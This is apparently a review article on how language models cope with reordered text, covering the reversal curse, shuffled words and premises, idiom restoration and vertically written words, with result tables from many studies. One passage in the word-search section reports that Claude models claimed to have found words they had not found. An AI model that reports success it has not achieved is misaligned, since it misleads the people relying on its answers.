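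Fixed shuffles are also hard for a left-to-right model because the order depends on the length of the sentence, which is not available to the model until the sentence ends. This difficulty has little to do with grammar.

### Do larger models learn any order?

All these models were small. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took larger models already trained on normal text and trained them further on Kallini and colleagues' languages. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its unaltered counterpart.

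| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | +1.1% | −0.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Reversal from a random point | +9.9% | +6.9% | +5.5% | +4.7% | +2.9% |
| Every other token first | +30.3% | +15.0% | +13.3% | +12.1% | +10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | +58.3% | +36.6% | +21.8% | +22.5% | +17.0% |
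| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +33.6% | +39.4% | +39.3% |

Jia and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that large models master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. For the fixed shuffle, the gap did not shrink between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models, and it was still 17% at 14B. Comparisons between model families are unreliable because the families differ in tokenizer and training data as well as size. Perplexity also cannot show whether a model is using meaning.

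The random shuffle gave the result expected from the chain rule. Larger Qwen models predicted English better, but no model can predict a random order, so the gap between English and shuffled text mostly widened with model size.

### The reversal curse

A model trained forwards contains the answers to backward questions only indirectly. Suppose it has learned how likely a description $B$ is after each name $A$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a name once the description is known:

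$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A)\,P(B\mid A)}{\sum_{A'}P(A')\,P(B\mid A')}$$

The sum runs over every possible name $A'$. To identify the composer of a piece of music, the model would have to check how well each possible composer predicts the piece. Training on sentences that put the composer first never requires this calculation.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can answer such questions anyway. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the question followed the trained order, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the scores were 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse, where the right name was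 no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

They also asked GPT-4 about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent from one of those pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. The model may also have avoided some questions about private individuals.

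Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem would remain even after training on the entire internet, because word frequencies are so uneven. When they trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and some other phrases intact, the models did much better on reversed questions.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a partial remedy that needs neither reversed text nor a new training objective. They analysed a one-layer transformer whose weights record how strongly each name supports every other name as an answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob, but the model gives every possible wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is.

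The researchers then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new facts but strengthen the link from each name to itself. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards weights that are small by a certain measure. The researchers prove that the smallest weights that fit both kinds of sentence also favour Alice as the answer for Bob. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, adding such sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%.

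The curse is therefore not an absolute limit of next-token training. However, the proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which it would have to learn in pretraining. Another of the paper's example sentences, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", comes close to teaching the model how to answer the reverse question.

### Models that generate in other orders

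Training a model to fill in blanks changes which predictions it is trained to make. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, which was trained this way, compared with 0% for Llama.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, repeated the comparison with newer models. On facts about invented celebrities, Gemma-3 4B scored near 0% in reverse after ordinary next-token training. It scored 45.0% when the researchers put a copy of each fact with blanks in front of the complete version. BERT, an older and smaller model that fills blanks using the text on both sides, scored 86.4%. But both methods scored 0% when the researchers never blanked out the name that answers the reverse question. Seeing text on both sides helped only when the models also practiced predicting that name.

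The researchers then looked for a single internal record of each fact that worked in both directions, and found little sign of one. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between them from steps to other facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, though their test could have missed a more complicated link.

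Masked diffusion language models, such as LLaDA, start from a row of blanks and fill it in over several steps, in any order. They learn by recovering tokens blanked out at random. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this training does not fully explain the models' advantage on reversed queries. Filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to find A when B is on the right, but the reversed query "B is ___" puts B on the left.

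Their explanation is that the two cases share weights. In a one-layer model, token B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for answer A in a blank at position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on where the tokens are. $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A and does not depend on position, because rotary embedding and ALiBi leave the value vectors unchanged. Training with B on the right therefore strengthens a link that the model can also use when B is on the left.

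They tested this on short sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. In the reverse test, the model had to recover the lowercase letter from the capital. One-layer diffusion models were right 97% to 99% of the time in the trained order and 34% to 56% in reverse, while a one-layer next-token model scored above 99% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. Changing the positional encoding had a large effect on reverse accuracy, as the theory predicts. For ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned position vectors, 43.1% with rotary embedding and 99.8% with ALiBi, and all three scored above 98% in the trained order.

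This is consistent with the finding of separate entries, because predicting B from A and predicting A from B use different links. A diffusion model uses the same link from B to A whichever side B is on. Next-token training on "A is B" strengthens only the link from A to B.

The theory covers only models with one layer. In LLaDA, which has many layers, fine-tuning on one direction steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other direction, but that probability stayed lower than in the trained direction. Diffusion models thus reduce the reversal curse but don't remove it.

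These 2026 tests all used small or medium-sized open models, so they do not show how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail on reversed facts. Models that reason before answering could also list candidate answers and check each one, which is roughly what Bayes' rule requires.

### Facts that are already in the prompt

The reversal curse applies to facts that a model has to recall from its weights. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. In that case, a model can find B in the prompt and get A from the words around it, without considering every possible name.

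The experiments on reordered languages measure how well a model predicts a language after training on it. Someone who pastes a scrambled sentence into a chatbot is instead asking a model trained on ordinary text to answer a question about it. Next-token training explains why models predict familiar orders better, but separate experiments are needed to test how well they understand a rearranged prompt that contains all the facts.

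## Shuffled words and sentences: what understanding survives

In 2021, two groups of researchers reported that language models hardly needed word order to do well on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests. When Thang Pham and colleagues shuffled the words in the tests, the models' scores changed little. Koustuv Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of the text used to train RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words. After fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks, it scored on average only 3.3 points lower than a RoBERTa trained on normal text.

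RoBERTa gets word order only from its position vectors, and a version trained without them lost 18.6 points. This doesn't fit the idea that order hardly matters, because removing the vectors should then have lowered scores little more than shuffling the words did. The averages also leave out CoLA because its results varied too much between runs. CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical, so word order should matter more there than in any other GLUE task.

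### Order that survived the shuffle

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, explained much of the puzzle. They took pairs of words from normal sentences and trained a simple classifier to tell from RoBERTa's vectors which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the model trained on shuffled text, and 50% (chance) for the model without position vectors.

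Most of this order probably came from Sinha and colleagues shuffling whole words before the tokenizer split them, which kept the pieces of a long word together and in order. A model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring tokens belong together. Short sentences also kept some order, since a shuffle often leaves a few words next to their original neighbours. Sentence length helps a little too, because a word like "thank" is common in short, formulaic sentences.

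The researchers then tried the shuffled models on harder tests than GLUE:

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled words | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense in two sentences) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| WinoGrande (finding what a pronoun refers to) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
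| ReCoRD (filling a gap, using a passage) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

WinoGrande uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the topic equally well. To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who did the explaining, and in English only the word order shows that. Guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on shuffled text beat chance by less than half as much as the normal model did. On an older set of such sentences, the shuffled-text model did no better than a model trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus.

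Even when shuffled, a sentence's words usually reveal its topic, and often whether it is positive or negative, which is enough for much of GLUE. But they don't reveal who did what to whom. WinoGrande and ReCoRD had some of the largest drops in score, and both had also been filtered to remove questions that a model could answer from word associations alone.

Models do even worse at predicting exact words in shuffled text. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* found that mBERT predicted 44% of the target words in intact sentences and XLM-R predicted 33%, but both predicted almost none when all the words were shuffled. This happened even in Russian, where word endings often mark the subject and object. Shuffling removes word order but also makes a sentence ungrammatical, so some of the drop may come from the text looking unnatural.

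### Finding an answer in shuffled notes

Much larger models can also recover a lot of information from shuffled words. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and had them extract the final answer. The models scored between 62% and 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled. They scored below 3% when random words replaced the originals, about the same as with no reasoning.

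Shuffling tokens instead of words lowered scores almost as much as replacing them. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.3% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.3%, presumably because this shuffle breaks up words. OLMo tolerated shuffled lines equally well before and after instruction tuning, so the ability seems to come from pretraining.

However, written reasoning usually states its result, often more than once, so a model could pick out the answer from the shuffled words without following the argument. Testing whether the models can find an error in shuffled reasoning would be more informative.

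### Restoring a fixed phrase

Kang and colleagues tested exact sequence more directly, using four-character expressions. They gave the twelve models the scrambled expressions with a plain prompt, with an instruction to reason in writing, and with three worked examples. The table shows how often some of the models restored the accepted order.

| Model | Plain prompt | Written reasoning | Worked examples |
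|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.1% | 31.5% | 52.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 41.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1% | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 21.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 15.8% | 12.6% | 39.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 21.0% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Qwen-3-8B scored lower when it wrote out its reasoning, but worked examples more than doubled its score, so its low score with the plain prompt is not a fixed limit.

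The prompts may explain part of these differences. Kang and colleagues write that the models had to give both the restored expression and its meaning, but the plain prompt printed in their appendix includes only a request for the meaning. The reasoning prompt includes an instruction to reconstruct the likely order. If the researchers used these prompts, some of DeepSeek-V3.2's improvement with written reasoning could come from that instruction. In a smaller test on 200 inputs, asking for only the restored expression gave 43.5%, about twice the average for the plain prompt.

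Human participants restored 88.6% of a sample in simplified Chinese, while the best model with the plain prompt restored 37.6%. However, the participants knew that their task was to restore the order.

Judging by Kang and colleagues' scores, the gap between explaining the meaning and restoring the order is smaller than it first seems. The researchers rated each explanation from 0 to 1 against dictionary definitions. The models averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 when the expressions were scrambled, and between 0.74 and 0.88 when they were in the correct order. In a separate check of the scoring method, correct explanations paired with a wrong order scored 0.78, while explanations that took the characters literally scored 0.44.

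The typical explanation of a scrambled expression therefore scored closer to a literal misreading than to a correct answer. For example, the characters for "city", "topple", "state" and "topple" were a scrambled idiom for extraordinary beauty, but Qwen-3-8B described the fall of a country and its cities. Some replies gave the right meaning with the wrong order, but scrambling clearly made the explanations less accurate too.

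An idiom test may also show little about understanding in general. The order of an idiom is partly conventional, so restoring it depends partly on memory. In a small test with GPT-4o and Qwen-3-8B, average recovery was 31% for common expressions and 10% for rare ones.

Memory explains only part of the models' success. Kang and colleagues invented expressions and assigned each a correct order. Models restored 16.8% of these, compared with 30.4% of real idioms. Random guessing among the 23 other orders would succeed about 4% of the time. The 16.8% may understate the models' ability, because an invented phrase can have more than one sensible order.

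Korean was the hardest language for the models, which averaged 5.7%, barely above guessing. Korean expressions are written in syllable blocks, which carry less meaning on their own than Chinese characters. People also found Korean hardest, restoring 46.5%.

Keeping neighbours together helped throughout. Among expressions that a model explained well in their normal order, it restored 18% of the scrambled versions that kept no original neighbouring pairs, 29% of those that kept one and 40% of those that kept two.

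### Restoring whole sentences

Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, found a similar advantage for local order in English sentences. They started from the small GPT-2 models that Kallini and colleagues had trained on altered English. They then fine-tuned a separate model for each of three alterations, using 100,000 pairs of altered and normal sentences:

```
English            the old dog slept by the warm fire
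local shuffle      old dog the the slept by fire warm
partial reversal   the old dog R fire warm the by slept
full shuffle       warm the dog by the fire old slept
```

The local shuffle moves tokens only within groups of three, and the "R" marks where the reversal begins. The researchers measured how often a model restored the exact sentence and how well, on a scale from 0 to 1, it restored grammatical links, such as "dog" being the subject of "slept". The short sentences came from speech and averaged about 12 tokens, while the long ones came from books and averaged about 47.

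| Alteration | Exact, short | Exact, long | Links, short | Links, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 29% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Local shuffle | 17% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Full shuffle | 23% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Longer sentences made the first two tasks easier and the third nearly impossible. Twelve different tokens have about 479 million possible orders, but only 1,296 if each token must stay within its group of three. Longer sentences also give more context, but this helps only when related words are still close together. Ravishankar and colleagues cite a study with a comparable finding in people. The brain's language network responded to shuffled sentences about as strongly as to normal ones when related words stayed close, but much less when they were far apart.

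After both kinds of shuffle, the models restored about half of the grammatical links in short sentences but fully restored a much smaller share of the sentences, perhaps partly because a shuffled sentence can have several good solutions. The short and long sentences also differ in whether they come from speech or books, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Mohammadi and colleagues write that after a full shuffle the model produced fluent English that was not the original sentence. Calling it fluent is generous, because when they measured perplexity with an ordinary GPT-2, the restored text scored about 1,400, compared with 129 for the original sentences.

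The study used models without ordinary pretraining so that they could not rely on knowledge of normal English. This makes sense for studying how a network learns to restore order, but a model trained on normal English might do much better.

### What happens inside the layers

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models by checking whether sentences with similar internal vectors in one model also had similar vectors in the other. Agreement was 0.47 when both models read normal sentences, 0.44 when one read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the same sentences with their words shuffled. Plain word lists scored 0.21, almost the same as shuffled sentences.

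The difference developed gradually through the layers. In the first layer, shuffled sentences matched the originals almost as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases. In deeper layers, paraphrases moved closer to the originals and became better matches than the shuffled sentences. Early layers seem to represent mainly which words are present, while later ones represent what the words mean together.

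*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller changes in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They shuffled the tokens within one continuous stretch of each of 300 Wikipedia passages. Shuffling 30% of a passage raised the smallest GPT-2's perplexity from about 50 to 410. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones raised it to about 5,300, so keeping the original words made a large difference even when their order was wrong.

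In the same GPT-2 model, the vectors for shuffled passages stayed relatively similar to those for the originals. This probably makes shuffling look milder than it is. Because of the causal mask, the text before the shuffled stretch has exactly the same vectors as in the original. (Typos and misspellings lowered the similarity more, partly because they changed the number of tokens and put the two versions out of line.)

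Induction heads tended to spread their attention more widely after a shuffle. This effect was much weaker in previous-token heads, presumably because they don't need to find an earlier match.

Chan and colleagues also replaced the output of one head at a time in the shuffled run with that head's output from the normal run. The heads that helped most tended to copy the tokens they attend to. This remained true after accounting for each head's layer and weight size, although the researchers caution that it does not prove copying caused the recovery.

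### The order of premises

Shuffling whole statements leaves the grammar of each one intact and, in formal logic, doesn't change the correct answer. But according to *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), Xinyun Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that models reasoned best when the premises appeared in the order the reasoning required. *Order Matters!* (2024) reports that in earlier work on deduction, shuffling premises could lower performance by more than 30%. The causal mask may be partly responsible for this sensitivity to order.

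A retest from October 2026 found almost no effect. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about queues of 4 to 1,024 people. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. However, the statements were already in random order, so this was an easier test that compared one shuffle with another rather than with an orderly sequence.

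A model could also answer the questions without connecting the whole chain. The questions were always about the two people at the ends of the queue, and each of these people appears in only one statement. If Amy is at one end and a statement puts her in front of Bob, then she is in front of everyone. The model only needs to find that statement, wherever it appears.

Changing the wording lowered accuracy more. When Jiang and Zhai reworded every statement like "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy", GPT-4.1 lost a further 9.1 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 11.2. This rewording changes both the order of the names and the relation between them, so a model has to track who stands where. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got more than 99% right on queues of up to 1,024 people, both in the original wording and with some statements reversed.

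Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, asked whether models that handle reordered rules well also ignore the order internally. Tao gave 16 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and asked for G(F(3)). Each problem's rules appeared in 50 different orders. Tao measured how far apart the models' average internal vectors were for different orders, relative to how much the vectors varied between problems in the same order.

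More accurate models separated the orders more clearly. The correlation between the accuracy and separation rankings was 0.86 in the easiest setting and 0.62 for three-step problems, where it became inconclusive after accounting for model size. A model can therefore give the same answer to every version of a problem while still representing the versions differently internally. Tao notes that the separation may reflect simple position information and that the study doesn't show that it improves reasoning. Like the queue test, this study reports no comparison between ordered and shuffled rules, so we can't tell from either how much of the drop from 2024 remains in newer models.

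Changing the order of statements can improve a model's reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested everyday inferences that combine a general statement, such as "birds fly", with a specific one, such as "Tweety is a bird". On one type of inference, putting the specific statement first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models tested. People also show order effects of this kind.

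Arithmetic word problems need more care than formal logic because their sentences often describe a sequence of events. If Ann has ten coins, loses half and then finds four, she ends up with nine, but if she finds the four first, she ends up with seven. *DIMSUM* (2025) points out that reordering clauses can change what readers conclude and what a pronoun refers to. Models may therefore lose some accuracy on shuffled word problems because the shuffling changed the problems themselves.

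### Moving phrases without changing the meaning

English grammar also allows some reordering that keeps the meaning. "Maslow proposed the idea" can become "The idea was proposed by Maslow". "Maslow" and "the idea" swap places, but the added words "was" and "by" show who did the proposing, whereas a random shuffle adds no words to show this.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* applied changes of this kind to three tests and compared 23 models on the original and rewritten versions. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average, and no model lost more than 2.4. On SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, the average score for overlap with the correct answer fell by 2.7 points. On a set of medical questions, it fell by about half a point out of 50. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the tests, and some of these small losses may come from faulty rewrites.

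Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy much more, by 7.7 points. The paper concludes that models rely more on particular words than on grammatical structure. But in its example, the rewriting changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. If many questions had changes like this, the synonym test partly measured whether models recognise a technical term under the wrong name.

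Larger models did not consistently handle reordered phrases better. Their scores tended to fall more than those of small models on MMLU and less on SQuAD. The MMLU result is partly an artefact, because the weakest models had little accuracy to lose. The smallest, with 270 million parameters, scored only 13% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

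## Words written vertically

A person can read a vertically written word by looking down the page, but a language model receives the page line by line, so it gets one letter of the word, then everything else on that line, then the next letter. In *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affects twelve models. Four were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and the rest were open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

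The researchers took 100 examples from each of five classification datasets, with roughly equal numbers for each label. GPT-4o-mini picked four key words in every example, or two in the dataset on grammar. A program then wrote those words vertically and left the rest of the text horizontal. It made a grid as tall as the longest chosen word, put one letter of each chosen word in each row, and filled the gaps with spaces so that the columns lined up. With two chosen words, "a dull and weak film" would look like this:

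```
a d and w film
  u     e
  l     a
  l     k
```

A person can look down two columns and read "dull" and "weak". The letters of the two words alternate in the sequence the model receives, as d, w, u, e, l, a, l, k. The sequence also has "and", "w", "film", a line break and some spaces between the "d" and the "u".

The vertical layout also uses more tokens. The normal sentence is five tokens, while the grid is about 20 under GPT-4o's splitting rule, because each new row adds a line break, two letters and two runs of spaces. Even a single word with no padding takes more tokens. Li and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer encodes "vertical" as one token when it is written horizontally and as 15 when it is written vertically, which matches eight letters plus seven line breaks.

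### How far accuracy fell

The table shows GPT-4o's scores and the averages for all twelve models, calculated from the paper's results. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, vertical | All twelve, normal | All twelve, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 95% | 68% | 94% | 63% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (the same question) | 90% | 65% | 90% | 57% |
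| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 87% | 47% | 84% | 49% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90% | 70% | 85% | 65% |

The fifth dataset, of toxic and harmless online comments, showed similar losses, so vertical words affect content classifiers too.

With 100 examples, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The losses are much larger than that, but most differences between models are not. GPT-4o did no better than the older GPT-3.5 on CoLA, and only 3 points better on SST-2. Li and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, on four of the datasets. The correct count is three, because their table lists a fall from 89% to 54% as 45 points instead of 35.

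Three graduate students took four of the tests and scored almost as well with vertical words as with normal text. On SST-2, for example, they scored 96.3% with vertical words and 96.7% with normal text. They had already seen the same texts in the normal layout and may have remembered some of them, although the researchers shuffled the order. Even so, the vertical layout keeps enough information for a person to answer.

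### Misread or missed?

The study has no control in which the chosen words are missing. It needs one because GPT-4o-mini chose the words that mattered most. A model that skipped "dull" and "weak" would have only "a and film" and would have to guess what the reviewer thought.

Several results look as if the models skipped the vertical words. Li and colleagues break down one unnamed model's SST-2 answers by label. The model called 80 of the 100 reviews positive, when only 46 were. It still recognised 85% of the positive reviews, down from 93%, but only 24% of the negative ones, down from 91%. A model that missed the critical words and defaulted to one answer would give similar results.

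As the researchers made more words vertical, accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. They say this was because most of the words that mattered were already vertical by then. Accuracy fell least on QNLI, probably because a model can often match a question to a sentence using the remaining horizontal words.

But the scattered letters could also make the rest of the text harder to follow. Deleting the words would distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy were the same with the words deleted as with them written vertically, the models would be getting nothing useful from the letters. If accuracy were higher after deletion, the letters would have been confusing the models, and if it were lower, the models would have been able to read some of the vertical words.

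This control matters most for CoLA. A sentence that has lost two important words is usually ungrammatical, and a model could reasonably also call the vertical layout ungrammatical. Half of the test sentences were grammatical, so a model that rejected all of them would score 50%. All twelve models scored between 47% and 52%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models could essentially no longer classify the sentences, but the models may have been judging the layout.

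### Why vertical words are hard to read

Li and colleagues blame the tokenizer and a lack of vertical text in the training data. Splitting words into letters can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B kept about 79% of its normal performance when Zheng and colleagues split all of its input into single characters. The same model was one of the twelve that Li and colleagues tested, and its SST-2 score fell from 93% to 51%, no better than guessing, when only four words per review were written vertically. The two experiments used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

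*The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that more breaks always make text harder for models to read. It describes an experiment that inserts spaces into anywhere from 0% to 100% of the gaps between letters. Performance at finding information in the documents did not fall steadily as that share rose.

Vertical writing also moves the letters apart. When a tokenizer splits a horizontal word, the letters stay next to each other, and models seem to depend on that. Yang and colleagues found that models recovered fewer words when the letters of a word could not attend to one another in early layers. In the vertical layout they still can, but a head that attends to the previous token will land on a space or a line break instead of the previous letter.

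As with the nine-word grid, a head that attends a fixed distance back can follow a column only if the spacing stays the same. Here the "u" of "dull" is six tokens after the "d", but each later letter is five tokens after the one before it. The distance also changes if a neighbouring word ends first or the text has more vertical words.

Word searches offer some evidence that separation matters. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a square of letters with spaces between them and asked for the coordinates of a given word, which could run in any of eight directions. The letters were equally fragmented in every direction, so fragmentation cannot explain differences between directions.

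Accuracy was highest for words running left to right, second highest for words running right to left, and lowest for words running up the page. The models found backwards words, whose letters are still side by side, more easily than words running down the page, whose letters are in the normal order. This result is only suggestive, because the models had to report coordinates, and counting rows may be harder for them than counting along a row.

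Interleaving probably adds to the difficulty. Zhuo and colleagues found that a model handled noise between letters much better when the noise was always the same character. In Li and colleagues' layout, the characters between a word's letters include letters from other words, which are hard to filter out as noise.

Even a single vertical word can cause an error, though. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "He appears miserable throughout as he swaggers through his scenes", only "miserable" is written vertically. The rest of the sentence follows the "m", and the remaining eight letters come after it in order, one per line. Llama-3.1-8B misclassified the sentence.

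The researchers examined the model's attention on this sentence. The model strongly linked "miserable" with the label "negative" in the normal version, but had no strong link between the separate letters and the label in the vertical version. The researchers found the same pattern in one other sentence.

Two examples are too few to establish a cause, and weak attention to the letters could be either the reason the model failed to recognise the word or a result of that failure. Dividing the attention given to one word among nine letters would also lower the weight on each letter, even if the model had read the word. A better test would copy the internal vector for the horizontal word into the vertical run, as Busigin and Pinter did for split words, and check whether the answer changed.

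### What helped

Li and colleagues tried three remedies: adding "think step by step" to the prompt, telling the model that some words were vertical and asking it to rebuild the sentence, and giving it three worked examples. The examples included a handwritten analysis that spelled out each vertical word and restored the sentence before giving the answer. The scores in the last two rows of the table are the plain prompt's score plus the gains they report.

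| Condition | GPT-3.5 on SST-2 | GPT-4 on Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 93% | 93% |
| Vertical words, plain prompt | 65% | 64% |
| "Think step by step" | 61% | 60% |
| Told about the vertical words | 67% | 72% |
| Three worked examples | 80% | 90% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the twelve models' average accuracy by no more than about 2 points on any dataset. In one example, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning but never connected the letters into words.

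Worked examples brought both GPT-4 and GPT-4o close to their normal accuracy. Given a review containing the phrase "overburdened with complicated plotting and banal dialogue", GPT-4 listed the letters of "overburdened", "complicated" and "banal", restored the phrase and correctly classified the review as negative. The smaller open models gained less, about 19 points for Gemma2-9B and 15 for Llama-3.1-8B.

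GPT-4 could therefore already read vertical words, since adding examples to the prompt didn't change its parameters. Its low score with the plain prompt measured whether it would detect and reassemble the words without examples. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored almost equally badly on SST-2 (65% and 67%), despite a real difference in their ability to read vertical words.

But noticing the words is only part of the problem. GPT-4 gained 8 points when the researchers told it about the vertical words, and 26 when they gave it worked examples. The examples also showed it how to read the words, by writing out "b, a, n, a, l" and then "banal". This puts the letters side by side in the model's own output, and it can then use the word as it would any other.

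Three reviews with their correct labels could make a model less likely to call everything positive, whatever the layout, and this may explain some of the gain. The study does not test worked examples with only horizontal text, which would show how large this effect is.

*Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) similarly reports that models internally encode which letters make up a word but do not actively use this information when asked about the letters.

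### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Li and colleagues' experiment on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The original experiment tested models from 2024 and earlier, and current models may do much better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) includes a related test, in which the whole problem runs down the first column of a grid, up the second, down the third and so on. This would not isolate vertical reading, because half the columns run upwards.

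Reasoning before answering barely helped in the word searches. Bai and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and with 16,000 tokens for it. On the five smallest grids for each word length, the model's accuracy on three-letter words was 95% both ways. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 30% to 35% on six-letter words but lowered it from 80.5% to 72.2% on nine-letter words. On the largest grids, the model scored almost zero. The Claude models nearly always reported finding the word, even when they had not.

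These averages cover all directions, and each setting had only ten runs, so small differences mean little. Six-letter words were also harder than nine-letter ones, which is odd. Claude 3.7 is an early reasoning model from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models of late 2026.

### Vertical Japanese and Chinese

Traditional Japanese and Chinese text runs from top to bottom, in columns ordered from right to left. Tests of this layout use images, which keep the columns intact and do not pass through a text tokenizer. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text*, Sasagawa, Kurita and Kawahara (2025) asked models to transcribe computer-generated pages. They measured the character error rate, the number of single-character corrections needed as a percentage of the length of the correct text. It can exceed 100% if a model writes too much.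 The table covers pages with one block of text.

| Model | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% | 112% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning | 0.06% | 0.10% |

GPT-5's rate may overstate its trouble with reading, because it sometimes produced no text at all, possibly because it had spent its token limit on reasoning. Fine-tuning on about 18,000 synthetic pages, both horizontal and vertical, nearly closed the gap for the open models, so their difficulty with these pages came mostly from their training data.

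The Qwen model often read vertical pages in the wrong direction, going across from the top left. *CHURRO* (2025) describes a smaller Qwen model making the same mistake on a page of Classical Chinese, while a version fine-tuned on historical documents got the order right. In both cases, the model that erred applied the modern reading order to a page that does not follow it. A model that treats "a d and w film" as a separate line makes a similar mistake.

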